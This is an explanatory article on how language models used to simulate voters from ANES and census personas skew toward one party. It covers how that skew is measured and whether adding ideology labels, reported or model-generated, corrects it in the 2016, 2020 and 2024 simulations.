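# Partisan skew in language-model vote simulations, and whether ideology features reduce it

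## Simulated voters and the measurement of partisan skew

A large language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Since 2022, social scientists have used such models to imitate survey respondents. In a vote simulation, which some researchers call silicon sampling, the researcher describes many people to a model one at a time, asks how each would vote, and adds up the answers. If the method works, the total should be close to the actual vote of the people described.

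Votes simulated by a language model sometimes differ from real votes in a way that favours one party. *Political-LLM* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) simulated the 2016 US presidential election and found that OpenAI's GPT-4o leaned toward the winning Republican side when the voter descriptions left out people's politics. It came close to the true vote share when the descriptions included an ideology label, which states where a person stands between very liberal and very conservative. To judge what such a label corrects, we need to know how a simulation produces its votes, which real votes they are compared with, and what counts as a skew.

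### From respondent to simulated vote

The raw material is a survey record. For one respondent it might hold an age, a sex, a level of education and a state. The researcher turns these entries into a persona, a short description of a person with an instruction to answer as that person. The persona goes into a prompt, the text that the model receives, together with the year and a question. A minimal prompt could read:

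> You are a 46-year-old married woman with a high-school education, living in Ohio. The year is 2016. Will you vote for Hillary Clinton, for Donald Trump, or do you have no preference? Reply with one option only.

The researcher's program records the option the model returns, then gives the next persona a fresh prompt. After a few thousand rounds, it counts the votes. This prompt gives the persona's age, education and state but doesn't mention politics, so the model can only infer a vote from associations in its training text. A sentence such as "You are somewhat conservative" would give it much more direct evidence of how the persona would vote.

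The method goes back to *Out of One, Many*, by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), published in *Political Analysis* in 2023. They used GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that simply continued whatever text it received. So they wrote each persona as first-person sentences about race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, churchgoing, political talk with family and friends, feelings about the American flag, and state of residence. (The personas for 2020 lacked the last two.) The text ended with an unfinished sentence, "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers recorded the probabilities that GPT-3 assigned to continuations such as "trump" or "republican" and "clinton" or "democratic". They counted a Republican probability above one half as a Republican vote.

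That cut-off can change the result considerably. If every persona had a 55 percent probability of voting Republican, the average would be 55 percent, but the Republican share counted after the cut-off would be 100 percent. Asking a newer model for a single answer has the same effect if the model always returns its most likely option.

Argyle and colleagues had a statistical reason for borrowing personas from a survey. Write V for a vote and B for a person's background. The overall vote in a simulation is then

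P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backgrounds,

where P(B) is how common each background is and P(V | B) is how people with that background vote. Internet users, whose text trained GPT-3, are not a cross-section of the electorate, so GPT-3's own P(B) would be off. The researchers replaced it with the backgrounds of respondents in a national sample. This repairs the mix of people and leaves P(V | B) exactly as the model has it. If the simulated total still differs from the vote of those same respondents, the fault lies in P(V | B).

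For 2012, GPT-3 gave the Republican candidate 39.1 percent of the two-party vote, against 40.4 percent among the survey's respondents. For 2016 the figures were 43.2 and 47.7, and for 2020 they were 47.2 and 41.2. Argyle and colleagues describe this as a mild overall bias, but the six-point error in 2020 is large by the standards of presidential elections. It also overstated the Republican share, which GPT-3 had understated for 2012 and 2016.

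They saw silicon samples mainly as a way to prepare for research on people. A team could try out question wordings, choose among measures and spot relationships worth testing before paying for interviews. One of their own experiments, in which GPT-3 listed words describing each party's supporters, cost $29. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science*, hope for broader uses, including forecasting how the public would react to a policy change. Researchers also still use the original 2016 material as a test bed. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes applying the procedure to the same 500 survey respondents in a range of configurations, so that any difference in the results comes from the researcher's choices and not from the respondents.

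### The survey behind the personas

Most of this work draws on the American National Election Studies (ANES). The project began in 1948 and provides free data on a nationally representative sample of American adults, according to the Center for Political Studies' *The American National Election Studies (ANES)*. The ANES (2026) codebook lists 4,270 respondents for 2016, 8,280 for 2020 and 5,521 for 2024. In 2016, the first round of interviews ran from early September to the day before the election, and the second round began the day after the election, according to the Center's *American National Election Studies releases 2016 election data*.

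Two of its questions, on ideology and party identification, matter throughout. Respondents place their ideology on a seven-point scale: extremely liberal, liberal, slightly liberal, moderate, slightly conservative, conservative, extremely conservative. They may also reply that they haven't thought much about it. (Li and colleagues also used seven points, but with different names, from "very liberal" to "very conservative".) Party identification comes from a two-step question. *Clarification of “apolitical” codes in the party identification summary variable* (DeBell, Krosnick and colleagues, 2009) documents that its wording has barely changed since 1952. Interviewers first ask whether people usually think of themselves as a Republican, a Democrat, an independent or something else. Those who name a party then say whether they are strong or not very strong supporters, and the rest say which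 party they feel closer to. Together, the answers form another seven-point scale, from strong Democrat to strong Republican.

A person can be both conservative and a Democrat, so the party and ideology scales provide separate information, and neither records a vote. The ideology scale is also a less reliable guide to someone's views. *Self-reported political ideology* points out that respondents may not understand the words "liberal" and "conservative", although researchers usually assume that people who describe themselves with these words hold matching policy positions. Any such misunderstanding carries over when an ideology label is copied from ANES into a persona.

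The vote is also self-reported. DeBell and Maisel (2022), in *Benchmark and Attrition Report for the ANES 2016 Time Series Study*, compared the survey with official results. After weighting, 78 percent of the face-to-face sample and 75 percent of the internet sample said they had voted, but true turnout was about 60 percent. Some people say they voted when they did not, and voters are more likely than non-voters to answer surveys. The survey's estimates of candidate choice were much closer, with Trump's support 2.1 to 2.4 points too low and Clinton's within about a point. Trump officially won 48.9 percent of the two-party vote, compared with the 47.7 percent that Argyle and colleagues took from ANES, so a simulation that reproduced the survey perfectly would still understate his share by a little over a point.

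### Measuring the error

The basic quantity is the Republican share, which is Republican votes divided by Republican plus Democratic votes. It excludes votes for other parties and personas with no preference. Suppose 1,000 personas in an invented state, Alder, cast 432 Republican votes and 468 Democratic votes, and the other 100 reply "no preference". The simulated Republican share is 432 / 900, or 48 percent. If the real share was 52 percent, the signed error (simulated minus real) is −4 points, meaning the simulation produced too few Republican votes.

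To combine states, Yu and colleagues weight each one by its electoral votes, the votes that it contributes to the formal election of the president. Larger states have more of them. With P(s) for the simulated share in state s, R(s) for the real share and E(s) for the electoral votes, their two main measures are:

Weighted absolute error = Σ E(s) × |P(s) − R(s)| / Σ E(s)

Signed bias metric = Σ E(s) × (P(s) − R(s)) / Σ E(s)

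The only difference is that the absolute error discards the signs before averaging. Here are two runs for Alder and two more invented states, Birch and Cedar, with shares in percent and errors in points:

| State | Electoral votes | Real share | Run A share | Run A error | Run B share | Run B error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alder | 20 | 52 | 48 | −4 | 48 | −4 |
| Birch | 10 | 51 | 45 | −6 | 45 | −6 |
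| Cedar | 10 | 57 | 63 | +6 | 51 | −6 |

In run A the weighted absolute error is (20×4 + 10×6 + 10×6) / 40 = 5 points. The bias metric is (−80 − 60 + 60) / 40 = −2 points, because Cedar's error cancels Birch's. In run B the absolute error is still 5 points, but the bias metric is (−80 − 60 − 60) / 40 = −5 points.

In run B the two measures have the same size, which happens only when every nonzero error favours the same party. Let G be the contribution to the weighted average from errors that favour Republicans, and L the contribution, taken as a positive number, from errors that favour Democrats. The weighted absolute error is then G + L and the bias metric is G − L, and these are equal in size only if G or L is zero. In run A, G is 1.5 and L is 3.5, so the weighted absolute error is 5 and the bias metric is −2.

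Yu and colleagues report one 21-state run with a weighted absolute error of 22.78 points and a bias metric of −22.78. Because the magnitudes match, readers can infer without state-level figures that the simulated Republican share was too low in all 21 states, up to rounding.

A bias metric near zero is much weaker evidence. If Cedar's error had been +14 points, the metric would have been exactly zero even though the absolute error would have been 7 points. Neither measure shows which party wins a state, and both runs predict the wrong winner in Alder and Birch.

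### Right totals from wrong votes

All of these measure aggregate accuracy, which is how close the simulated vote share is to the real one. Individual accuracy is the share of people whose simulated vote matches the vote they reported. Perfect individual accuracy guarantees a perfect total, but the total can be right even when many individual votes are wrong. For example, 47.7 percent of the 2016 ANES voters voted Republican. If each voter were randomly assigned a vote with a 47.7 percent chance of being Republican, the expected total would be exactly right, but about half of the individual votes would be wrong.

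GPT-3 did far better than that in Argyle and colleagues' simulation of the 2016 election. Its vote matched the respondent's in 87 percent of cases, and its Republican share was 4.5 points too low. If that share counts votes after the cut at one half, roughly 9 percent of respondents were Trump voters with a simulated Clinton vote and 4 percent were Clinton voters with a simulated Trump vote, so much of the error cancelled in the total. Agreement was also very uneven, at 97 percent for strong partisans and 62 percent for independents who lean to neither party.

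Argyle and colleagues aim for a distribution of answers that resembles the human one, and do not claim to predict how particular people answer. Because GPT-3 generates text partly at random, they would not expect each answer to match its respondent's even if the distribution were perfect. This standard is fair for a national total but poor for studying how groups such as young men or churchgoers voted, because the total can be accurate even when the estimates for groups are far off.

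### What "political bias" refers to

Papers on simulated voting use "political bias" to mean at least three things. One is a skew toward the winner, an error that favours whichever party won the election. Another is a standing party preference, which favours the same party whatever the result. The third is an over-representation of dominant viewpoints in the training text, which Li and colleagues name as one possible source of biased predictions. This over-representation might help explain either kind of error, but errors in simulated votes cannot establish it without evidence about the text itself.

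Results from a single election are often not enough to distinguish a skew toward the winner from a fixed partisan preference. Republicans won the presidency in 2016, for example, so a surplus of simulated Republican votes that year is consistent with both. Comparing elections with different winners separates the two explanations. Democrats won in 2012 and 2020 and Republicans won in 2016 and 2024, so a skew toward the winner should produce signed errors that alternate between negative (too Democratic) and positive (too Republican), whereas a fixed Democratic preference should make all four errors negative.

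GPT-3's errors in the original study were −1.3 points for 2012, −4.5 for 2016 and +6.0 for 2020, which fits neither pattern. The 2020 error is harder to interpret because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019 and could not have included the result. GPT-3 erred toward the Democrats in both elections that the text did cover, although they won in 2012 and lost in 2016, but two elections are very little evidence.

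### The need for a benchmark

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) prefer not to use the word "bias" for a model's politics. They point out that in statistics bias is the difference between an estimate and the truth. Applied to a model's politics, the word usually means a departure from political neutrality, which has no settled definition. They instead measure ideology as a pattern of expressed positions, much as other political scientists do with legislators' votes, and they placed 43 models on the same scales as members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and voters.

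The objection has a good answer for vote simulations. Yu and colleagues argue that election results offer a clear ground truth, and the simulated share minus the real share is a bias in the statistical sense. Researchers still have to choose between respondents' reported votes and the official count as the true result, but in 2016 the two differed by only about a point.

The answer does not carry over to a model's own opinions, meaning those it expresses without an assigned persona. No record shows what position GPT-4o should take on abortion, so researchers have to choose a standard. Stray (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, counts a response as neutral when it wins as much approval as possible from opposing groups while keeping their approval balanced. In ratings by 7,434 participants, the default responses of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama lean liberal, while Grok's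 do not. Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, compare models' predicted votes with recorded parliamentary votes. These records are as factual as an election result and can show which parties a model's positions resemble, but not which party, if any, they should resemble.

Results about a model's default answers and results about its simulated voters can't substitute for each other. Aldahoul and colleagues stress that a model's positions depend on the role in the prompt, so each model has a family of response patterns rather than a single underlying ideology. A model whose default answers lean liberal may still produce too many Republican votes when it answers as specific voters, such as a 46-year-old from Ohio.

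## The 2016 voting simulation that found the skew

Li and colleagues' 2016 voting simulation takes up one short section of *Political-LLM*, a long overview of how political scientists use language models. GPT-4o came close to the real vote once the personas included respondents' self-reported ideology, which is not very surprising. More interestingly, it did about as well when it had to infer the ideology itself. If this holds up, researchers could simulate voters from census statistics, which contain no information about ideology.

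### The two-step prompt

Li and colleagues ran four models on the 2016 ANES. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, cheaper GPT-4o-mini, along with two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 that have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training. In some runs the personas carried the respondents' own ideology labels, and in others the model generated the labels. They also ran GPT-4o once without the political features. They compared every run with the 47.7 percent Republican share among ANES voters.

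The procedure is adapted from one in *Towards More Accurate US Presidential Election via Multi-step Reasoning*, which Yu, Weng and colleagues first posted in October 2024, before *Political-LLM* appeared in December. Three of the six authors also worked on *Political-LLM*. The two papers use the same survey and main model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Yu, Weng and colleagues asked GPT-4o to vote as synthetic people whose traits matched census statistics, and it produced too many Democratic votes, even in Alabama. The error was smaller with personas from the 2020 ANES, which included ideology. When the researchers deleted the ideology entry, the predictions shifted again. They concluded that including ideology reduced the error. Their synthetic people had no ideology entry, so they asked the model to generate ideology labels for them.

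The first prompt contains a persona, the year and both parties' policy positions, and asks how the persona would describe its politics. The model can choose one of seven positions from "very liberal" to "very conservative", or give no answer. The second prompt repeats the persona, adds the chosen label as a fact about the voter, and includes the candidates' biographies. It asks for a Democratic vote, a Republican vote or no preference. For example, if the model chooses "somewhat conservative" for a 46-year-old married woman in Ohio, the second prompt describes her as somewhat conservative and asks for her vote.

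It isn't obvious why this should help. The model infers the label from the persona, so the label adds no information about the voter. (The policy positions and biographies are extra information, but they are the same for every voter.) Write B for the background in the persona, L for the generated label and V for the vote. The two-step procedure amounts to

P(V | B) = Σ P(V | B, L) × P(L | B), summed over all labels.

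This is an identity in probability theory. A forecaster with consistent beliefs would get the same P(V | B) by predicting the vote directly from the background. If GPT-4o's total changes when it predicts ideology first, its direct and two-step answers are inconsistent. Any improvement then comes from a better way of asking, not from more information about the voters.

### Results by model

In Li and colleagues' simulation, GPT-4o moved toward the Republicans, who had won the election, when it was given no political features. Their text doesn't state the simulated shares, but the 2016 runs by Yu, Weng and colleagues give an idea of the scale. GPT-4o's Republican share in those runs was 63.25 percent with no ideology label, 46.84 percent with the survey's labels and 48.38 percent with generated labels. Both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B came close to 47.7 percent with either kind of label.

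The skew was "toward the winning party" only in the sense that Trump won the presidency, which he did with fewer votes than Clinton. Most of the ANES voters chose Clinton, so a correct simulation would put her ahead, but GPT-4o gave Trump a large majority. His simulated share was also far from his official two-party share of 48.9 percent, so GPT-4o was not simply reproducing the national vote count.

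The small models did worse. GPT-4o-mini's generated labels clustered on the winner's side, which in this election was the conservative one, regardless of the persona. Li and colleagues describe this as a general tendency of the small models, but Llama 3.1 8B tended not to choose the Republican option when it had to vote.

The two-step procedure can fail if the model misjudges the voter's ideology, or if it places the voter sensibly but then chooses the wrong vote. An accurate vote total doesn't show that both steps worked, because their errors can cancel out. Checking the first step requires comparing the ideology labels themselves.

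### Checking the generated labels

Li and colleagues made this comparison in a seven-by-seven grid. Rows show the ideology respondents reported, and columns show the ideology the model generated for them. Each cell holds the people with one combination of the two, such as those who called themselves moderate and whom the model labelled very conservative. Exact matches lie on the diagonal. If a model puts nearly everyone on the conservative side, most people in every row fall in the same few columns.

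The grid contains information that a vote total does not. The three invented models below label the same 100 people on a scale reduced to three positions. The entries give the numbers labelled liberal, moderate and conservative, in that order. In the last row, 10 percent of those labelled liberal, 50 percent of those labelled moderate and 90 percent of those labelled conservative vote Republican.

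| Reported ideology | People | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberal | 40 | 32 / 5 / 3 | 16 / 8 / 16 | 4 / 8 / 28 |
| Moderate | 20 | 5 / 10 / 5 | 8 / 4 / 8 | 2 / 4 / 14 |
| Conservative | 40 | 3 / 5 / 32 | 16 / 8 / 16 | 4 / 8 / 28 |
| All | 100 | 40 / 20 / 40 | 40 / 20 / 40 | 10 / 20 / 70 |
| Exact matches | | 74 | 36 | 36 |
| Republican share | | 50% | 50% | 74% |

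Model Y's labels are useless for describing individuals because it gives liberals and conservatives the same mixture of labels. That mixture happens to match the population, so model Y's Republican share is the same as model X's. Model Z has as many correct labels as model Y, but its Republican share is 24 points higher. Like model Z's labels, GPT-4o-mini's clustered on one side and depended little on the persona.

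Model Y would give an adequate total for this sample, but it would fail on a sample with more conservatives. We therefore can't conclude from the totals near 47.7 percent for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B that their labels were good. Whether they were depends on how much the labels change from row to row in the grid.

The model's options also have different names from those in ANES. In the prompt from Yu, Weng and colleagues, the liberal ones are "very liberal", "somewhat liberal" and "closer to liberal". Matching the positions in order pairs the survey's "liberal" with "somewhat liberal", although "somewhat liberal" sounds at least as close to the survey's "slightly liberal". A model could therefore place a voter correctly and still land one cell off the diagonal. Misses by one position are weak evidence of a bad label, but labeling a self-described liberal "very conservative" is a real error.

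### Conservative labels and few Republican votes

Llama 3.1 8B tended not to give Republican answers, which is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' report that the labels small models generated leaned toward the winner. If this model's labels did too, many of its personas should have been conservative, and conservative personas should mostly vote Republican.

One possible explanation for the skew is the "no preference" option. The Republican share leaves out personas with no preference, so it falls when a model gives this answer for Republican voters, even if the model adds no Democratic votes. Suppose 1,000 voters split 477 Republican to 523 Democratic, as in the ANES benchmark, and the model answers "no preference" for half of the Republicans. That leaves about 238 Republican and 523 Democratic votes, a Republican share of 31 percent, which would look like a strong Democratic preference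 even though every vote the model cast was correct. Counting all three answers would show whether this had happened.

The model may also have been reacting to the order of the options, since Yu, Weng and colleagues list the Democratic option before the Republican one. A small model that tends to pick the first option will produce too many Democratic votes regardless of the label. Reversing the order would quickly show whether this happened. Training may also have made Llama 3.1 8B reluctant to express support for Trump in particular. Replacing the candidates' names with party names or invented names would help test this.

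Whatever the cause, Llama 3.1 8B's simulated 2016 votes leaned toward the loser, so language models do not always favour the winner in such simulations. Its results also show that an ideology label is useful only if the model acts on it. A researcher who looked only at the ideologies it generated would expect a Republican surplus and get the direction of the error wrong.

### A control for only one model

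To measure how much an ideology label reduces a model's error, one needs to know the error without the label. The experiment involved four models and three kinds of persona: with reported ideology, with generated ideology, and without politics. Li and colleagues ran the personas without politics only on GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 70B did well with labels, but it might have done well without them. For the small models, we can't tell from this experiment whether the generated labels reduced an existing skew, left it unchanged or made it worse.

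This also limits what the experiment can show about model size. It includes two useful comparisons between models from the same company, GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 70B with Llama 8B. In both pairs, the larger model's total was closer to the truth when it generated its own labels. This fits the idea that inferring ideology takes a fairly capable model, though two pairs are little evidence. The comparisons don't show whether larger models have less skew when no label is present.

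Even for GPT-4o, the skew may not be entirely political. A model that always returns the most likely vote exaggerates small leads, as a cut-off at one half can. If 55 of 100 voters with the same background voted Republican, the model will predict 100 Republican votes, an error of 45 points. Suppose 60 of these voters call themselves conservative and 40 call themselves liberal, and that 50 of the conservatives and 5 of the liberals voted Republican. Given these labels, the same model will predict 60 Republican votes, an error of 5 points. The error falls because the labels split a mixed group into two more uniform ones, which can happen even if the model has no political bias.

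Generated labels cannot help in quite this way. A model that always picks the most likely label will give 100 identical personas the same label, and then the same vote. Random variation in the model's replies would make the labels vary somewhat, as would differences between personas. But a model working from the persona alone cannot determine which of two otherwise identical people is the liberal. If generated labels bring the total down to the right level, they probably do so by moving whole groups of similar personas from one party to the other. Reported and generated labels could then give almost the same Republican share while assigning votes to different people. Measuring accuracy on individual votes would show whether this happened.

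### Whether the model knew each voter's party

The biggest uncertainty about the result is whether the personas included each voter's party identification when GPT-4o inferred their ideology. If they did, GPT-4o could have inferred "very conservative" from "strong Republican" without using the voter's age, church attendance or state. The vote would also have been easy to predict, with or without the ideology label, and party identification would explain the accurate total.

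Yu, Weng and colleagues don't make clear whether their prompts without ideology still included party identification, which is one of the ten ANES variables they list. They report removing the ideology scale and describe the result as a prediction from purely demographic data, which would be accurate only if they had also removed party identification. But they don't mention removing it, and they use "demographic" broadly enough to include a person's feelings about the American flag.

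The size of the error suggests that at least some of the prompts left out the voter's party. GPT-4o gave Trump 63.25 percent when the true figure was 47.7 percent. If every prompt had included party, the model could hardly have overshot by 15 points without giving Trump the votes of many self-described Democrats. That seems unlikely, since even GPT-3, given both party and ideology in its personas, matched the votes of 97 percent of strong partisans in 2016.

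Yu, Weng and colleagues did not ask GPT-4o to generate ideology for respondents to the 2020 survey, because the 2020 data lacked state of residence and patriotic feelings about the flag, and they expected this to make the inference harder. This also suggests that the model was not given each person's party, since party is a far better guide to ideology than state.

These clues make it less likely that every prompt included party, but some may have. The researchers may have removed party from the prompts without ideology and kept it in those with generated labels. The two conditions would then differ in both party and ideology, so comparing them would not show which mattered. If no prompt included party, the finding is more impressive, because GPT-4o would have inferred ideology from traits such as race, church attendance and political interest well enough to correct the total.

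The control in *Political-LLM* has a related problem. Li and colleagues describe it as a run without political features, in the plural, so it may have left out more than ideology. If it also left out party identification, the improvement from adding the features back measures the combined effect of party and ideology, not of ideology alone.

This matters because party may well explain most of the simulation's accuracy. Qi, Lyu and Luo (2024), in *Representation Bias in Political Sample Simulations with Large Language Models*, simulated votes in the United States and Germany with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model. The American results were generally better. They attribute the high accuracy to the ideology and party information in ANES and to Americans' tendency to stick with their party. In Germany, where governments are usually coalitions, some people vote strategically, and party and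 ideology predict votes less well. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from comparing two countries that differ in many other ways.

A cleaner experiment would test the same personas with neither party nor ideology, with party only, with generated ideology only, and with both. The model would have to generate the ideology label before seeing the party. If party alone brought the total to about 47.7 percent, the label would be unnecessary whenever party is known. If generated ideology alone did so, researchers could use it with data that contain no political information, which is where they need it most.

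### How precise the totals are

Li and colleagues report no sample size, repeated runs or confidence intervals. These omissions matter much more for the comparison between the two kinds of label than for the overall skew. If they had used only 500 personas, the usual 95 percent margin of error around a share near one half would be about 4.4 points. With all 4,270 ANES respondents, it would be about 1.5 points. In the runs by Yu, Weng and colleagues, GPT-4o's error without ideology was more than 15 points, well outside either margin.

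Yu, Weng and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's generated ideology labels brought the 2016 total even closer to the benchmark than the respondents' own labels did, with an error of 0.68 points compared with 0.86. The difference of 0.18 points is about 8 votes in 4,270, and a slightly different prompt or a second run might easily reverse it. This result doesn't show that GPT-4o labels people's ideology more accurately than they do, especially since a single total can't show which labels are correct.

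The benchmark may not be precise enough for such comparisons. Yu, Weng and colleagues describe the 4,270 ANES respondents as people who took part in the election, and say they calculated the Republican share across the entire sample. But about a quarter of the respondents did not report voting. If the researchers included these people in the simulation, they compared the simulated votes of voters and non-voters with the real votes of voters only. Suppose a quarter of the personas were non-voters and the model gave them a Republican share ten points higher than it gave the voters. The simulated Republican share would then be 2.5 points too high, even if the model had predicted the voters perfectly. That is more than the error of either kind of label, though far less than the skew without ideology.

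Missing answers are a smaller concern. The four models in *Political-LLM* had response rates of 99.8, 99.6, 96.9 and 92.6 percent. At the lowest rate, if 47.7 percent of the answers were Republican, the Republican share for all personas could be anywhere from 44.2 percent (if every missing vote were Democratic) to 51.6 percent (if every missing vote were Republican). At 99.8 percent, the range is only 47.6 to 47.8 percent. The extremes are unlikely, but response rates may well differ between kinds of persona. A fair comparison would drop the respondents whose personas have no answer from the benchmark too.

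Repeated runs would take little effort and would show how much the total varies by chance, but they wouldn't reveal an error that the prompt produces every time. To detect that kind of error, researchers need to vary the wording, the order of the options and the policy summaries, and check whether the skew and its correction persist.

### Newer models

All four models date from 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them. The weaknesses of GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B may have little bearing on current systems, since placing a described person on an ideological scale is not hard for a capable model. It is harder to tell whether newer models would share GPT-4o's skew. A newer model might make better inferences from a persona, but its training data also contains more about past elections, and exposure to the results is one possible source of the skew.

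*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026) tests a somewhat later model in a setup that resembles the run without political features. It uses GPT-4.1 to predict the votes of 2024 ANES respondents from ten traits, such as race, education, household income, sexual orientation and number of children. The personas include neither party nor ideology. The test does not replicate the 2016 experiment, because it covers a different election and has no version of the personas with an ideology label.

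The design does have two features that would improve a replication. GPT-4.1's knowledge ends in June 2024, five months before the election, so it cannot have learned the result in training. An error in favour of the winner would need some other explanation. (June 2024 is also before Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, so the model depends on the prompt for that.)

The study also runs a multinomial logistic regression, which predicts which of several options a person will choose. This helps to separate errors caused by the language model from errors caused by missing information in the personas. If a regression fitted to real votes also predicts individual votes badly from the same ten traits, the traits probably contain too little information, and a better language model won't fix that. If the regression does well and GPT-4.1 does not, GPT-4.1 is misusing the information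 it has. Li and colleagues' experiment has no such comparison, so it can't show how much of GPT-4o's error on personas without political features could have been avoided by better use of the remaining traits.

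## Three ways of prompting, tested on the 2016, 2020 and 2024 elections

Yu, Ye and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the 2016 and 2024 elections, which Republicans won, and the 2020 election, which they lost. The April 2025 version of their paper compares three prompts, one with an ideology label and two without. When the personas came from ANES and had no label, the error favoured one party in 2016 and the other in 2020. When they came from census data, it favoured Democrats in both 2020 and 2024.

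### The prompts

The demographic prompt gives the model a persona and the year, and has it choose a Democratic vote, a Republican vote or no preference. The background prompt adds the parties' policy agendas and the candidates' biographies. The label prompt adds an ideology label to the background prompt. Normally the model generates this label itself, as in the 2016 test by Li and colleagues.

In their companion paper, Yu, Weng and colleagues explain that they expected the demographic prompt to give much the same answer for every election, since only the year and the candidates' names change. So they took agendas and biographies from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, and had Meta's Llama 3.1 405B summarise them because its wording seemed more balanced than GPT-4o's. They added the label last, after the 2020 ANES runs suggested that ideology was important.

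### A skew that changed sides

These are GPT-4o's Republican shares for ANES respondents, in percent, with the errors in points:

| Prompt | 2016 share | 2016 error | 2020 share | 2020 error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic | 63.25 | +15.55 | 30.14 | −11.06 |
| Background | 66.38 | +18.68 | 10.02 | −31.18 |
| Label | 46.84 | −0.86 | 46.79 | +5.59 |
| Respondents' reported votes | 47.7 | | 41.2 | |

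Without a label, GPT-4o gave Trump too many votes in 2016 and Biden too many in 2020. A fixed preference for one party can't produce this pattern on its own. The agendas and biographies increased the error by about 3 points in 2016 and 20 points in 2020.

With the demographic prompt, GPT-4o's simulated votes changed far too much between 2016 and 2020. Their Republican share fell by 33 points, while the real share among respondents fell by 6.5 points.

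Yu, Ye and colleagues write that the prompts without ideology underestimated Democratic support in 2020, but the predicted Republican share was below the true one, so these prompts overestimated Democratic support. Yu, Weng and colleagues make a similar mistake in a figure caption, where they say that both prompts overestimate Republican support. In their main text, they correctly say that without ideology, the predictions shift toward the party that won that year.

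They also propose to judge the ANES runs by whether the predicted winning party matches the actual winner. By this test, the demographic prompt was right both times, and the label prompt was wrong about 2016 because it gave Trump less than half of the vote. But Trump did get less than half of these respondents' votes. The test favors predictions skewed toward the winner, so the error in the vote share is the better measure.

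The 10 percent share for 2020 also bears on the open question of whether the personas without ideology included party identification. Of every 1,000 respondents with a two-party vote, 412 voted for Trump. If only 10 percent of the simulated votes were Republican, at most about 100 of those 412 can have received a Republican vote. GPT-4o therefore assigned at least three quarters of the real Trump voters to Biden or to no preference. It is unlikely to have done this to people whose personas called them strong Republicans, so the background prompt for 2020, at least, probably left party out.

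The reversal itself is uncertain because the 2020 personas lacked the state and flag entries. If GPT-4o associates warm feelings about the flag with a Republican vote, removing them would lower the Republican share in 2020 no matter who won. Running the 2016 personas without those two entries would settle this with little extra work. The missing entries can't easily explain the effect of the background material, though, because adding that material left the personas unchanged and raised the Republican share in one year but lowered it in the other.

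The biographies might have revealed who won. Ballotpedia updates its pages on politicians, so a biography collected in 2024 could mention that Trump or Biden went on to become president, unless someone removed that detail. This would explain the striking number as a fault in the prompt, not in the model. A replication should check the summaries for such details.

### Whose labels these were

The 2020 figure in the last row of simulated shares uses respondents' own labels rather than generated ones, so it is not evidence that generated labels work.

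The source of the ideology labels behind the 2016 figure of 46.84 percent is less clear. A footnote by Yu, Ye and colleagues implies that the model generated them, but Yu, Weng and colleagues, who ran both versions, say they were the respondents' own. The second account is more detailed and probably correct. If so, both label results in the table come from reported ideology, and only the ANES run here that gave 48.38 percent tests generated labels.

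Using the reported labels also removes the two-step reasoning. If the label comes from the survey, the model doesn't generate it, and the label prompt is just the background prompt with ideology included. Yu, Weng and colleagues had already run that prompt and report a 2020 share of 46.7 percent, almost the same as the 46.78 percent they later give for the label prompt. The jump from 10 to 47 percent therefore shows how much GPT-4o relies on a stated ideology and isn't evidence for reasoning in steps.

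The two label results are also suspiciously similar. GPT-4o's predicted share was 46.84 percent in one election and 46.79 percent in the other, although the real share dropped by 6.5 points. Guessing 47 percent both times would have been as accurate. For 2020, GPT-4o was also only 0.4 points closer to the actual result than GPT-3 had been for Argyle and colleagues, although GPT-4o was much newer and was also given the agendas and biographies.

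Some of the remaining 2020 error may come from the survey. Pew Research Center's *Behind Biden's 2020 Victory* (2021) puts Biden's lead in the national popular vote at 4 points, so Trump won about 48 percent of the two-party vote. Among the ANES respondents, he won only 41.2 percent. If conservative 50-year-olds who liked Trump were less willing to answer surveys than those who didn't, the respondents would be more Democratic than their personas suggest. A model that correctly predicted how conservative 50-year-olds vote overall would then predict too many Republican votes for the respondents. The respondents' votes are still the right benchmark for simulating them, but a model can't match those votes if the personas leave out the reason for the difference.

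### Simulated states

The state simulations are a better test of generated labels because their synthetic personas had no ideology label to restore. The Census Bureau publishes figures for small areas rather than individual records, so a program called SynC generates the individuals. For each synthetic person, it draws one random number per trait, with the numbers correlated as the traits are. It converts each number to a percentile and looks up the value at that percentile in the trait's local distribution. A synthetic person with more education therefore tends to have a higher income.

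Each persona had eleven traits, including age, ethnicity, education, occupation, income and place of residence, but nothing about religion or politics. The researchers sampled at least 4,269 people per state, enough for a 1.5-point margin of error. They covered five reliably Republican states, five reliably Democratic states and eleven swing states.

For 2020, Yu, Ye and colleagues report these values of the signed bias metric:

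| Prompt | Signed bias metric, 2020 (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Demographic | −22.78 |
| Background | −14.97 |
| Label | +0.34 |

Only the demographic prompt gave too low a Republican share in every state. The background material reduced the Democratic skew by about 8 points for the synthetic voters, but increased it by 20 points for the ANES personas in the same election. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the biographies simply revealed the winner, since that should have pushed the synthetic voters toward Biden as well. The effect of the same kind of material apparently depends a great deal on what else is in the persona.

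Adding a generated label almost eliminated the average error, an effect too large for sampling noise to explain. Yu, Weng and colleagues report that the label prompt still picked the wrong winner in Arizona, which Biden won, and in North Carolina, which Trump won. Both states were close, so these errors may have been small, and they partly cancelled because they went in opposite directions.

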